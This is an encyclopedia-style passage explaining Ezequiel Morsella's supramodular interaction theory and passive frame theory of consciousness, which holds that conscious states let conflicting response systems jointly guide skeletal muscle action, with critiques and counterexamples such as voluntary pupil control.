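# Supramodular Interaction Theory and Consciousness as Conflict Resolution for Action

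## The question of what consciousness does for an organism

Supramodular interaction theory is a psychological theory of what consciousness is for. Ezequiel Morsella, then a psychologist at Yale University, proposed it in 2005. He argued that the human brain contains several large systems that can each move the body in their own way, and that conscious states allow these systems to influence the body's movements together. Someone holding their breath under water, for example, feels an urge to inhale and an urge not to, and both urges influence what they do. Passive frame theory, which Morsella and four co-authors published about ten years later, proposes that consciousness makes this possible by presenting contents side by side, without making any decisions itself.

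Morsella claims that conscious states are present all the time, whether or not anything is in conflict, and that their function is to handle conflict. Readers often encounter a slightly inaccurate version of the theory. *Morsella's Passive Frame for Action Conflict Resolution*, an online summary from Closer To Truth, describes conscious states as arising when several systems must act on the muscles at once and their directives conflict.

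### What "consciousness" means here

The word "consciousness" can mean wakefulness, self-awareness or many other things. In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), Morsella used a more basic definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who proposed that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Morsella called these phenomenal states. Examples include pain, breathlessness, love and the yellow patch that lingers after a bright light. Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella (2024), in *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures*, add a tune stuck in the head and a phone number someone is trying to remember. They also point out that a conscious state may last only a moment, make no sense (dreams often don't) or, like some smells, have no location in space. They call any single thing a person is conscious of a conscious content, and everything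 the person is conscious of at one moment the conscious field.

Heredia Cedillo and colleagues relay the neuroscientist Björn Merker's complaint that the definition is circular, because "something it is like" already presupposes "consciously like". The complaint is fair, since Nagel's phrase identifies consciousness without saying what it consists in. That is probably enough for a theory of function, because readers only have to agree that a toothache is conscious and the workings of the pupil are not.

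### Two questions about experience

The "hard problem", as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is how brain tissue, or any physical system, produces experience. Morsella set this problem aside, observing that people understand in outline how lungs and kidneys work but have no comparable understanding of how neurons produce pain. He instead asked what experience contributes to behaviour once it exists, which he called the "softer problem".

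The second kind of question can be answered without answering the first. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, long before anyone knew what makes heart muscle contract. The two questions are not completely separate, though. Morsella conceded that how conscious states physically perform their function is itself a version of the hard problem, and he left it outside the theory.

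The softer problem is difficult because the nervous system does so much without experience. People lift a cup without being aware of which muscle fibres have to contract, or when, and they put words in grammatical order without knowing how. *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system* (Morsella, Godwin and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which people pressed the correct one of two buttons in response to a stimulus they did not consciously see. Any proposed function of consciousness has to be something that unconscious processes like these do not already do.

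### By-product or adaptation

One answer is that consciousness does nothing for an organism. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the classic statement of this view in his 1874 essay *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. The essay opens with the seventeenth-century idea that the living body is a mechanism, which science can explain as it explains other physical processes. If that mechanism accounts for everything an animal does, consciousness has no effect on the animal's behavior. The Spectator of 7 November 1874 quoted the passage in which Huxley described animal consciousness "simply as a collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power over it than a steam whistle has over the locomotive. Huxley went on to apply this view to human beings. Philosophers call it epiphenomenalism, and it still has defenders. Morsella counted the psychologist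 Steven Pinker and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne among them.

The American psychologist William James took the other side, devoting a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to rejecting "the automaton-theory". James Rowland Angell also held, in 1907, that conscious states play a useful part in an organism's life. Morsella sided with them, and his most interesting reason concerns pleasure and pain. Pleasant feelings accompany approach and unpleasant ones accompany avoidance. Morsella pointed out that injuries hurt and drinking when thirsty is pleasant, rather than the reverse. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have shaped them, and an animal that felt pleasure as it fled a fire would survive as well as one that felt pain. James had already made this argument, asking why burning should not be a delight and breathing an agony if feelings have no effects.

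An epiphenomenalist can reply that the brain activity that pulls a hand from a flame may also produce the pain, by some fixed law. The movement and the pain would then always occur together, even though the pain does nothing. But this reply leaves the fit between feeling and behaviour as a brute fact about which brain activity goes with which feeling, whereas the view that feelings influence behaviour can explain it. The argument therefore gives some reason to think feelings are useful, but falls well short of proving it.

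Morsella had two further objections. The first is that epiphenomenalists still have to explain why experience seems to accompany nervous activity and not, say, fermentation or photosynthesis. The second is that, in 2005, it was an open question whether anything like the neural networks of the day could carry out all human cognitive operations. This objection is now dated, because artificial networks have since taken on a great many of those operations, but Morsella's own position never depended on the answer. He allowed that other machinery might achieve what conscious states achieve, and claimed only that in human evolution these states happened to be the solution that natural selection produced. Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella (2012), in *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, are more cautious still, calling it premature to declare consciousness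 functionless before anyone understands its place in nature.

### The integration consensus and its gap

A recurring proposal among researchers who think consciousness does something is that it brings together brain activities that would otherwise run independently. Morsella named this idea the integration consensus. Its most influential version is the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Baars pictured the mind as a large collection of specialised unconscious processors with a shared workspace between them. In his theory, whatever enters the workspace becomes available to processors throughout the system, and a person is conscious of this widely available information. For example, once the smell of smoke enters the workspace, it can influence memory, speech and the choice of a way out of the building.

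Consciousness and widespread brain activity do seem to go together. Poehlman and colleagues cite a finding that deliberate swallowing involves substantially more brain regions than reflexive swallowing, and another that during deep sleep, sounds activate only the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive them. It is harder to tell from such comparisons whether consciousness depends on widespread activity or the reverse, because a person who swallows on purpose is also attending, preparing and following an instruction.

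Morsella did not dispute the consensus but thought it too general, because a great deal of integration happens unconsciously. In the McGurk effect, reported in 1976, a person who watches a speaker mouth "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hears "da". The brain combines sight and sound into a syllable that neither sense supplied, and the listener doesn't notice that they disagree. Similarly, a ventriloquist's audience hears the voice come from the puppet because the brain resolves the conflict between the locations of the sound and the movement, and only the outcome reaches consciousness. So integration does not in itself require consciousness, even when it combines different senses. In *The Primary Function of Consciousness in the Nervous System*, Morsella, Krieger and colleagues (2007) therefore reduce the problem to which kinds of integration do require it.

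A defender of the workspace might reply that combining two senses is local integration, and that the workspace is for global integration. That seems reasonable, but it requires a definition of "global" that doesn't implicitly mean "conscious", and Morsella found no such definition.

Complexity and control also fail to distinguish conscious acts from unconscious ones. The reflex that adjusts the pupils is complex but entirely unconscious. It responds to light, arousal and the distance at which the eyes are focused, and it keeps the two pupils matched, so that covering one eye widens the pupil of the other. Doctors can elicit it in comatose patients. Control, which Angell had favoured in a more sophisticated form, fails because feedback loops control reflexes very precisely. Defining conscious acts as those under *conscious* control would be circular.

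### Modules and muscles

Morsella's answer uses two pieces of background, one from the philosophy of mind and one from physiology.

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor described parts of the mind as modules, specialised processors that each perform one task, such as detecting motion, without access to information in the rest of the mind. This isolation is called encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues extend the term to conscious contents, and call a content encapsulated when neither will nor knowledge can directly change it. Nausea is an example, since knowing that it serves no purpose does not relieve it. "Supramodular" means above the level of the module. Morsella is interested in interactions between larger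 systems, each of which draws on the outputs of many modules.

The body has three kinds of muscle. Skeletal muscle moves the limbs, face, tongue and diaphragm, and a person can move it at will. Smooth muscle works the gut, airways, blood vessels and pupils, and cardiac muscle drives the heart. People cannot directly control either of these at will. Textbooks have long called skeletal muscle "voluntary", but this is only partly right, because people also use it to blink, breathe and shift their posture without meaning to. A wink and a reflexive blink both use skeletal muscle, though only the wink is deliberate. Smooth muscle widens the pupil, and nobody can do that simply by deciding to.

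Physiologists have known since at least the nineteenth century that skeletal muscle is the only kind under direct conscious control. According to Morsella, no theory had explained why. He made that fact the centre of his own theory, in a principle he called PRISM, for "parallel responses into skeletal muscle".

### Older ideas behind the theory

The problem of many influences sharing one set of muscles goes back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 described a "final common path" that every process affecting movement has to share. A person can say only one word at a time, for example, however many are competing to be said. The 2016 article by Morsella and colleagues compares this arrangement to one steering wheel with several drivers. Morsella also traced the idea of consciousness as integration at least as far back as Sherrington.

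A second source is ideomotor theory, which Hermann Lotze and Emil Harless introduced in the middle of the nineteenth century and James made famous. According to the theory, the mental image of an action's effects tends to bring the action about unless something opposes it, while the detailed instructions to the muscles remain unconscious. Poehlman and colleagues illustrate this with a soldier who had lost his lower arm and appeared on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Electrodes on the remaining muscles of his upper arm controlled a robotic hand, and within a few trials he could make it grasp. When the interviewer asked how he knew which muscles to use, he replied that he had no idea and just imagined the grasp. The anecdote does not establish whether such an image has to be conscious to work. Modern ideomotor theorists take no position on that, so Morsella needs separate evidence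 for the role of consciousness.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra distinguished between how an act is carried out and whether it is worth doing. Hunger, for example, affects whether a person reaches for bread but has little effect on how they reach. Bindra assigned the execution of an act to an instrumental system that handles objects in the same way whatever the animal's needs, and treated the motivational side of a response separately. Morsella kept this distinction and proposed several systems on the motivational side, for needs such as food, water and air.

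### From 2005 to the present

The original paper appeared in *Psychological Review*, and the short 2007 restatement followed it. The 2012 review tied the theory more closely to ideomotor processing and to research on anaesthesia. Passive frame theory dates from 2015 and appeared in print the next year in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes replies alongside its main articles. The passive frame article drew about thirty.

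Morsella's theory remains a minority view among many theories of consciousness. Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, reviewed 68 articles from 2007 to 2017 and found 29 theories, including passive frame theory. Nine of the articles dealt with workspace theories, and 18 of the theories rested on a single article each. A 2022 debate on five leading theories did not include Morsella's, though Mudrik et al. (2025), who wrote up the debate, acknowledge that the five cover only part of the field.

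Morsella, who had moved to San Francisco State University by 2007, has continued to develop the ideas with students and colleagues. *Encapsulation and subjectivity from the standpoint of viewpoint theory* (Morsella, Velasquez and Yankulova, 2022) returned to encapsulation, and the 2024 paper with Heredia Cedillo and Lambert considered which other creatures are conscious. The most recent work, a November 2025 commentary by Morsella, Brauer and colleagues titled *Attention, the homunculus, and the Greek theater effect*, supports the view that attention is an effect of other brain processes and not a cause. On this view, there is no need for a homunculus, the imaginary little person inside the head who watches and decides.

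## Supramodular interaction theory and the conflicts that are felt

To find out which kinds of integration require consciousness, Morsella looked at conflicts. Processes in different parts of the nervous system often conflict, and people feel some of these conflicts intensely while never noticing others. If the felt conflicts share a property that the unfelt ones lack, that property may show what consciousness contributes.

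Morsella compared processes that people can be conscious of, such as pain, with processes that nobody seems to be conscious of, such as the pupil reflex. Researchers more often compare a new task with the same task after practice has made it automatic. But a new task also takes more attention, so it is easy to mistake the effects of attention for those of consciousness. Morsella thought his comparison made this mistake less likely.

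### Felt and unfelt conflicts

In the ventriloquism and McGurk effects, sight and sound disagree, and the brain resolves the conflict before the listener hears anything. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other. Viewers see the house for a while and then the face, rather than a blend, although both pictures are there the whole time. They don't feel the competition that decides which one they see. Morsella's list of unfelt interactions also includes flavour, which combines taste and smell, and hunger, which combines information about blood sugar, fats and temperature.

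When you carry a scorching plate to the dinner table, pain inclines you to drop it, the prospect of losing the food inclines you to hold on, and you feel both inclinations. A swimmer trapped under ice feels an urge to inhale and an urge not to. A thirsty person with only painfully cold water to drink feels the thirst and the pain together. Morsella's other examples include dieting, fighting off sleep at the wheel and practising guitar scales until the fingers bleed.

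People in these situations can't switch the feeling off, but they can resist acting on it, at least for a while. Someone holding a hot enough plate will eventually let go anyway. Morsella claimed that running across hot sand to reach water is as unpleasant as doing it for no reward. That is probably too strong, since stress and expectation can dull pain, but he only needs the weaker claim that people can't simply decide not to feel pain.

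He also distinguished felt conflicts from ordinary dilemmas. Someone deciding between holidays in Granada and Hawaii can forget about Hawaii after choosing Granada, but someone who has decided to hold their breath still feels the urge to breathe, and it keeps growing.

In an unfelt conflict, people know the result but not that there was a conflict. They hear "da" without knowing that what they saw conflicted with what they heard. When a conflict is felt, they are aware of both sides but not of how the brain resolves it. The swimmer feels two urges and finds herself still holding her breath. Morsella thought that the outcome of a felt conflict, if the brain represents it at all, might show up only in behaviour. He inferred that conscious states arise after most perceptual processing, and possibly before the brain has selected an action.

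Many people would object that they are conscious of deciding to hold on. Morsella could reply that the intention to hold on is one of the conflicting inclinations, and that feeling it doesn't reveal why it prevailed. That seems right. But while the first half of the reversal is obvious to anyone who has watched a ventriloquist, the second half then depends on what counts as being conscious of an outcome.

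Neither duration nor importance separates the conflicts people feel from the ones they don't. Binocular rivalry can last for minutes without feeling like a struggle. Misjudging where a predator's growl came from could be fatal, yet the brain locates sounds without any such feeling.

### Instrumental and incentive systems

Morsella proposed that people feel conflicts between large response systems but not conflicts within one. He defined a response system as a collection of modules with a common concern, much as a kidney is a collection of tissues with a common purpose. In ventriloquism, the eyes and ears supply different evidence on a single question, roughly what happened and where. The burning plate raises two questions, how to get it to the table and whether to keep holding it, and no single system deals with both.

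The instrumental system, which Morsella adapted from Bindra's, controls how a person reaches, grips, walks and aims. The system represents a candy cane the same way before and after a child learns that it is edible, and the child would pick it up in the same way. It can learn without reward, as rats do when they explore a maze and later use what they learned to find food. Morsella called the system "cool" because its goals carry no emotion. If food lies under a heavy slab of ice, a starving person's instrumental goal is to lift the ice.

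This system also has privileged access to skeletal muscle. A person can raise an arm the moment they intend to, but they can't make themselves hungry or unafraid in the same way. Morsella left the reason for this to evolutionary biology.

The incentive systems deal with whether to act and how much. Morsella listed nine basic classes, each of which can produce certain acts by itself, without consciousness.

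| Class of incentive system | Acts it can produce by itself |
|---|---|
| Air intake | Inhaling, gagging, yawning, some coughing |
| Tissue damage | Automatic blinking, sneezing, coughing, shifting posture, scratching an itch, reacting to tired muscles, pulling away from pain |
| Food intake and water intake (two classes) | Licking, chewing, swallowing, and an infant's rooting and sucking |
| Elimination (three classes) | Urinating, defecating, regurgitating |
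| Temperature | Moving away from uncomfortable heat or cold, being less active when warm and more active when cold |
| Sleep onset | Closing the eyes, losing muscle tone |

All of these systems are inflexible. The food-intake system produces an appetite for tasty food even when the person knows the food is poisonous, because that knowledge lies outside the system. In this way a response system resembles one of Fodor's modules. Unlike a module, it draws on many kinds of information, and its outputs are always available to consciousness.

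Morsella left out higher-level motives such as affection, aggression and curiosity to keep the theory simple enough to test. He also admitted that each entry on his list is a family of systems. His example was a person who feels an itch and muscle fatigue at the same time. Both belong to the tissue-damage class, but because the person feels them together, Morsella concluded that separate systems must produce them.

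This is a weak point in the theory. If people feel conflicts only between systems, researchers need a way to count systems that doesn't depend on what people feel. Otherwise, whenever someone reports a felt conflict within one system, a defender of the theory can divide that system in two. Morsella hoped later research would identify the systems and their basis in the brain, but his 2005 list came from textbook bodily needs, which are a reasonable starting point but don't provide an independent count.

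### PRISM and the search for a dividing line

The body has many concerns that never become conscious. The kidneys and heart can interfere with each other badly enough to kill a person, as in some kinds of heart failure, without the person feeling the conflict itself. Morsella needed to explain why the concern with air is conscious while the concern with blood pressure isn't. Without an explanation, his theory could not predict which conflicts people would feel.

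He had already rejected complexity and controllability because of the pupil reflex. Memory and the influence of prior knowledge on perception were other candidates, but both help to produce illusions and the perception of depth, and people are unaware of that processing. Some felt conflicts also need almost no memory, such as pulling out a thorn or bracing against a falling weight.

Morsella then found a pattern in what the body does rather than in what it senses. Inhaling, coughing, blinking, scratching, swallowing, urinating and every other act in the table use skeletal muscle, and so does suppressing them. The processes that stay unconscious from start to finish use smooth or cardiac muscle.

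Digestion fits the pattern well. Morsella and colleagues note that people are conscious of chewing and defecating, which require skeletal muscle, but not of peristalsis, the waves of smooth muscle contraction that move food along the gut in between. Breathing follows a similar pattern. People can feel and resist the urge to inhale, which uses the diaphragm, but they have no comparable urge to widen their airways.

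This led Morsella to PRISM, the principle that a concern is conscious if its tendencies could ever conflict with skeletal muscle plans. The conflict only has to be possible. Seeing yellow makes little difference to someone gazing at the sun, but it matters to someone picking ripe fruit, so yellow qualifies. Morsella explained reactions to films and novels similarly. For most of human history an approaching attacker was real, and a horror film frightens people in their seats because it activates inflexible systems that have no access to the fact that the attacker on screen isn't.

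In Morsella's view, skeletal muscle matters to consciousness because several encapsulated systems compete to use it. The muscle itself has no special power to produce consciousness. By this reasoning, if evolution had put the pupil under the joint control of hunger, pain and deliberate aiming, controlling the pupil would involve consciousness too.

### Consciousness without conflict

In his 2005 paper, Morsella wrote that when an adaptive response requires certain kinds of information, "phenomenal states are called into play". Readers could easily take this to mean that consciousness switches on when systems disagree and off again afterward. Sattin and colleagues give a similar impression in their 2021 review by describing the later passive frame theory as one in which consciousness determines muscle outputs when motor plans conflict.

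Morsella concluded that the response systems are chronically engaged, meaning that they contribute to the phenomenal field all the time, whether or not they conflict. The food-intake system affects what a person feels after a large meal as well as before it, and the instrumental system provides a view of the room even when the person doesn't intend to move. To say that "consciousness arises when systems conflict" is therefore to confuse the function of conscious states, which is to resolve conflict, with the conditions under which they occur.

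Morsella compared chronic engagement to traffic lights, pool filters and the machines that return balls in a bowling alley. Running them continuously wastes some energy, but it removes the need for a device that detects when to turn them on. The kidneys also filter blood continuously, whatever its condition. In the brain, such a device would have to recognise a conflict between systems that can't communicate with each other, so it would already have to do much of what consciousness does. This makes chronic engagement more plausible than it might seem, although it doesn't show that consciousness evolved this way.

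Everyday experience does not fit the principle neatly. People absorbed in a game can go for hours without noticing hunger or a filling bladder. A defender might say that these states still affect the background of experience but the player does not attend to them. It is hard to see how anyone could check this from the player's own account.

Chronic engagement also means that researchers can't confirm the theory by showing that consciousness appears when conflict does. A person lying calmly in a bath is conscious and has no conflict, as Morsella expected. Researchers instead have to find out whether acts that reflect several systems at once ever happen without consciousness.

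### The hot plate, system by system

Suppose that a hungry person is carrying a plate of food and realises halfway across the room that it is burning their fingers.

The tissue-damage system receives signals about heat and injury from the skin, and produces pain and an inclination to let go of the plate. The food-intake system combines the sight and smell of the food with signals about the body's reserves, and produces hunger and an inclination to hold on. Neither system has the information the other uses. The instrumental system tracks the table, the chairs and the tilt of the plate. It can represent the plate on the table or in pieces on the floor, and it can guide the person's steps whether or not the person is in pain.

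Morsella held that these outputs can affect one another only in the phenomenal field. The pain, the hunger and the view of the table are present there together, and the person crosses the room with the plate still in their hands. Several inclinations have shaped what an onlooker sees as one purposeful act. Poehlman and colleagues call this an integrated action and add, following the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that conflicted acts tend to be slower and easier to disrupt.

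Without consciousness, the body would still move, because each system can use skeletal muscle directly, but each act would reflect only one system. The fingers would open as soon as the heat triggered the withdrawal reflex, no matter how hungry the person was or how near the table. Morsella claims that continuing to hold a hot object requires consciousness, while letting go of it doesn't. If the plate were only lukewarm, the same three systems would still contribute to experience, but the person would have nothing to withstand.

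Congenital insensitivity to pain roughly illustrates what happens when one of the systems is missing. People with the condition sense temperature, touch and pressure normally, but they feel no pain that would make them stop, and the resulting injuries can be fatal. Morsella made the same point with the example of the food under the ice. Without the food-intake system, a person wouldn't care about the food. Without the instrumental system, they wouldn't know how to reach it, and without the tissue-damage system, they wouldn't mind hurting themselves on the way. He concluded that the three systems could not work together without phenomenal states. That doesn't follow, because the example shows that each system contributes to the act but not what connects them, and an unconscious connection would explain the act equally well.

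Most people who hold on to a burning dish do so to avoid breaking it, ruining the meal or embarrassing themselves in front of guests, rather than because they are hungry. Morsella mentioned the cost of the dish and the effort of cooking again, but none of his nine classes covers those concerns. The basic theory therefore explains only a simplified version of the example. This is acceptable at an early stage, as long as nobody takes the full example as support for the short list of systems.

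### Predictions and ways to be wrong

Because chronic engagement makes the mere presence of consciousness uninformative, Morsella based his predictions on what unconscious processes should be unable to do:

- Nobody can unconsciously perform an instrumental act for an incentive. A person might pull a joystick without awareness, since joysticks invite pulling, but a reward would not make them pull it more often. The same goes for pressing a lever to get food or avoid a shock.
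- Nobody can unconsciously suppress or weaken any of the tendencies in the table, including blinking, scratching and inhaling.
- Subliminal words such as "resist" or "endure" can't make people tolerate cold water or loud noise for longer than usual.
- Nobody can unconsciously learn or perform an instrumental act that tires the muscles, because enduring fatigue involves the tissue-damage system.
- A food-deprived person with food already in their mouth can't refrain from eating it unless they are conscious, and subliminal messages can't help anyone keep to a diet.

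According to Morsella, unconscious processes can produce elaborate movements, some simple learned associations, and acts that a single system already favours. Subliminal stimuli can also influence a response system. But he held that unconscious processes can't set one system against another.

He said the theory would be false if anyone showed that two response systems can interact unconsciously, or that a person can unconsciously suppress any of the more than twenty tendencies he listed. He also predicted that if researchers temporarily switched off the brain regions responsible for consciousness, for example with magnetic stimulation, acts that combine several systems would disappear. Experimenters have since tested several of these claims.

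Failures to act are much weaker evidence, because Morsella regarded conscious states as necessary for these acts but not sufficient. A patient who can't seek food when hungry may still be conscious. Morsella also noted that people can't suffocate themselves by holding their breath, because they can hold it only while conscious. This fits the theory, but someone who faints loses much besides consciousness, and any of those losses might restart breathing.

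Morsella rejected the simpler hypothesis that consciousness exists to inhibit action, because the nervous system inhibits things unconsciously all the time. Poehlman and colleagues add the example of breathing faster than normal for a reward, which combines two systems without suppressing anything.

Two everyday facts seem to contradict the predictions. Healthy adults restrain urination through hours of sleep, including long stretches when they are probably not conscious. Breathing also pauses briefly during every swallow, even in sleep, although inhaling and swallowing belong to different systems on Morsella's list. He could reply that storing urine is part of the elimination system's own work, and that swallowing has a built-in pause in breathing that requires no conscious resolution. Both replies are plausible, but they imply that evolution can coordinate two systems without consciousness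 when the same conflict recurs often enough. The theory then needs to explain why this didn't happen for breath-holding under water.

### Felt events in the gut and heart

The muscle boundary seems to face obvious counterexamples. Intestinal cramps are painful contractions of smooth muscle, palpitations are felt beats of cardiac muscle, and nausea is a conscious state that seems to come from the stomach. Morsella and colleagues wrote in 2007 that people will never be conscious of activities such as peristalsis, but people with a bad stomach bug might be conscious of them.

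The theory has a fairly good reply, since PRISM concerns what a system can make the body do, not where a sensation comes from. Cramps hurt, and pain makes people curl up, lie still or hold their abdomen, all of which use skeletal muscle. Nausea discourages eating and may precede vomiting, and Morsella had listed regurgitation among the elimination tendencies. Palpitations can make a person stop running. But people don't feel an urge to speed up peristalsis or slow the heart that they could then resist, as they can resist an urge to cough. People can notice that a scene looks brighter when their pupils widen, but the change in brightness comes after the pupil reflex has occurred.

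Poehlman and colleagues say that the theory specifies which kinds of integration require consciousness and was never meant to list everything a person can feel. They also accept that many experiences have little connection with muscle plans today, and compare them to enjoying a painting with eyes that evolved to find fruit.

These replies make the claim that conscious contents can influence skeletal muscle hard to refute with anything people report feeling. If a sensation qualifies because it could influence some skeletal muscle act, then almost every sensation qualifies, because people can talk about it and speech uses skeletal muscle. The converse claim, that systems competing for skeletal muscle always have conscious outputs, is easier to refute. Researchers could do so by finding such a system whose output nobody ever felt.

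In *Possible origins of consciousness in simple control over "involuntary" neuroimmunological action* (2018), K. B. Clark proposes that consciousness may have originated in control over immune responses, which Morsella had classed with the processes that never become conscious. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige list Clark among the critics of Morsella's theories, some of whom ask whether voluntary control evolved partly to regulate conflicts inside the body.

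The brain does influence immunity. *Neuro-immune interactions in tumors, immune-related disorders, and infections* describes loops in which the central nervous system detects and integrates immune signals, then sends back outputs that regulate the immune response. But these loops work as reflexes, and a reflex can integrate information without awareness, as the pupil's does. An immune response would challenge PRISM only if people could feel and direct it as they direct a hand. Feeling ill during an infection isn't enough, because it makes people rest and stop eating, which Morsella's theory already allows for.

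### Control over the pupil

Biofeedback is a more direct challenge, because people who can see a measurement of some bodily process often learn to change it. *Through the eye to the brain* reports an experiment in which people enlarged and shrank their pupils at will. When they shrank their pupils, they also responded faster and more consistently in a task that involved pressing a button when they heard an unusual tone. Kubie (2013), in *Voluntary Control Over Pupil Size*, discusses a report that patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, could communicate through their pupils.

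Most of this control is probably indirect. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, so people can widen them by doing arithmetic or imagining something frightening. Poehlman and colleagues distinguish this from the direct control a person has over a finger. Similarly, a nurse can watch a comedy to change her mood after a hard day, but she can't change it by will alone. Indirect control doesn't contradict PRISM, because the person directs a thought and the pupil responds automatically.

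In 2005, Morsella imagined a laboratory in which people had to directly suppress the pupil reflex to obtain food, and asked whether they would come to feel what it is like to constrict or dilate a pupil. He thought they would not, because evolution had fixed the range of conscious states, and linking the pupil to the need for food had apparently offered no advantage in the human past.

Sixteen years later, *Direct voluntary control of pupil constriction and dilation* (Eberhardt, Grön and colleagues, 2021) reported that D.W., a 23-year-old psychology student at Ulm University, had the ability that Morsella had only imagined. He had discovered it at about 16, when he was rolling his eyes to relax them after long sessions of computer games and a friend noticed that one pupil had shrunk. On command, he could narrow his pupil by about 2.4 mm, from an average starting size of about 5 mm, and widen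 it by about 0.8 mm.

Eberhardt and colleagues tested the known indirect methods. Mental arithmetic widened his pupil by only about 0.2 mm. When he widened it on command, his skin conductance, a measure of arousal, didn't rise, and he could chat easily. Looking at a nearer object narrowed the pupil by about 0.55 mm, less than a quarter of what he could achieve at will. Even a bright screen narrowed it by only about 1.5 mm.

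Focusing was harder to rule out because D.W.'s lens changed focus strongly when he narrowed his pupil, though hardly at all when he widened it. The researchers therefore showed him small shapes so close to his eye that his lens could no longer bring them into focus. He could still make out shapes at closer range when he narrowed his pupil at will, which suggests he was doing more than focusing. A brain scan showed activity in areas associated with voluntary action, but the statistical thresholds were lenient and there was only one participant.

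The researchers concluded that D.W.'s control was direct or indistinguishable from direct, but accepted that they might have missed an indirect trick. Even if the trick involves focusing, his case still counts to some extent against the boundary between skeletal and smooth muscle, because the muscle that focuses the lens is also smooth. People normally operate that muscle by looking at something near, which also makes skeletal muscles turn the eyes inward, but D.W.'s eyes didn't turn inward much. In 1895, the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev described a similar case, a 37-year-old woman who could widen her right pupil on request, with slight pain near the temple.

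D.W.'s own description is the most direct evidence on Morsella's guess. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying that narrowing the pupil feels like "gripping, tensing something" and widening it like "fully releasing, relaxing the eye". That sounds very much like what it is like to constrict and dilate a pupil. He may instead be feeling the focusing muscle, or may have learned to interpret changes in his vision as a sensation of effort, but Morsella's guess now looks doubtful.

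D.W.'s case challenges the restriction to skeletal muscle but does less damage to the rest of the theory. He controls his pupils consciously, so he isn't an example of systems interacting without consciousness. In a way he even supports the central idea, since he can feel the muscle that came under his deliberate control. Morsella could revise PRISM to cover any muscle that several response systems can direct, with skeletal muscle as the usual example. This would fit his remark that skeletal muscle isn't intrinsically special. But the revised principle would be harder to apply, because identifying these muscles requires a theory of the response systems, whereas anyone can look up which muscles are skeletal.

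### What sorting examples can establish

Much of the 2005 argument consists of sorting familiar cases into felt and unfelt. This works well for refuting general claims, because a single counterexample, such as the McGurk effect or the pupil reflex, is enough.

Morsella's examples do less to establish his own claim. He chose them himself, and the pattern he found has other possible explanations. Skeletal muscle produces acts whose results people can see and learn from, which might explain its link with consciousness. People can also control it at will, so the link might come from voluntary control in general and have little to do with settling conflicts. Even a perfect match between felt conflicts and skeletal muscle would not show whether the feeling helps to settle the conflict or merely accompanies it. Morsella anticipated the complaint that he had only described when conscious states occur,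 and answered that his theory also predicts specific deficits when they are absent. It does, but the case for the theory then depends on whether those predictions are correct.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe the evidence for the theory as mainly "taxonomic and behavioural", which seems fair. They particularly stress the comparison with smooth muscle, because without it the evidence would support only a general link between conflict and feeling. They read Morsella's theory as compatible with people feeling the state of their organs, but as explicitly excluding any role for consciousness in conflicts confined to the autonomic nervous system, which controls smooth muscle, cardiac muscle and glands. Other theories may imply that consciousness does have a role in these conflicts, though the reviewers had to infer this from what those theories' proponents wrote.

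That disagreement would be worth testing, but nobody can test it properly yet. Most ways of disturbing the body's internal regulation also involve skeletal muscle or deliberate intentions. Researchers have no validated way to tell whether a person is conscious of an internal bodily state without asking them, and answering uses skeletal muscle too, because the person has to speak or press a button.

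## Passive frame theory and how the conscious field guides action

Morsella claimed in 2005 that response systems can jointly influence the muscles only through conscious states, but he did not explain how feeling two urges at once lets both affect a single act. To try to explain this, Morsella and colleagues built passive frame theory out of six existing ideas, including ideomotor theory, the integration consensus and PRISM. They argued that these ideas together require the body's response to any one conscious content to depend on all the other contents present at that moment. Those other contents are the "frame" in the theory's name.

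### The creature in the cave

Morsella and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary mammal, somewhat like a human but much simpler. It is conscious and can breathe, move around and avoid injury. It has no grammar or taste for music, and it can't make itself hungry or frightened by picturing food or danger.

The animal is resting in a warm cave. It can see an opening that leads outside, but for hours it does nothing in response. Then it smells smoke. It leaves through the opening, though hesitantly, because it is still inclined to stay where it is warm.

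The opening looks the same after the smoke as before it, and the cave is just as warm. Yet the animal now responds to the sight of the opening by going outside, after hours of seeing it and staying put. Its hesitation suggests that the warmth still has some influence on it as it leaves. The theory has to explain how one new smell can change the animal's response to something it was already looking at.

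Morsella and colleagues chose the smell of smoke as a clear example of a new content because it adds something to the conscious field where there was previously nothing. A person in a dark room still has a visual experience, of blackness, but a person in odourless air has no experience of smell at all and, without memory, would not know that they had the sense.

In a commentary on the article, Richard Lathe asked how the animal could tell that smoke is dangerous, given that many people enjoy pipe tobacco and smoked salmon. He suggested that either evolution has made the smell aversive or the animal has learned to associate it with feeling sick. Both answers fit the theory, because past learning can contribute to the unconscious processing behind a smell.

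### From unconscious processing to a single act

Every conscious content starts with unconscious processing. Morsella and colleagues call the processors that do this work "content generators" and think of them as modules in Fodor's sense. A generator may draw on the senses, stored knowledge and the brain's control systems, but the animal experiences only the result. For example, someone who sees the word HOUSE usually hears it in their head without trying to, although the sound has nothing in common with the marks on the page.

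Generators can activate one another, but they can't pass on what they produce. The generator for orange might trigger another one to produce a sound, but it can't supply that generator with the colour. If injury destroys the generator for orange, the person no longer experiences orange, and no other generator can take its place. Morsella and colleagues credit this idea to Merker.

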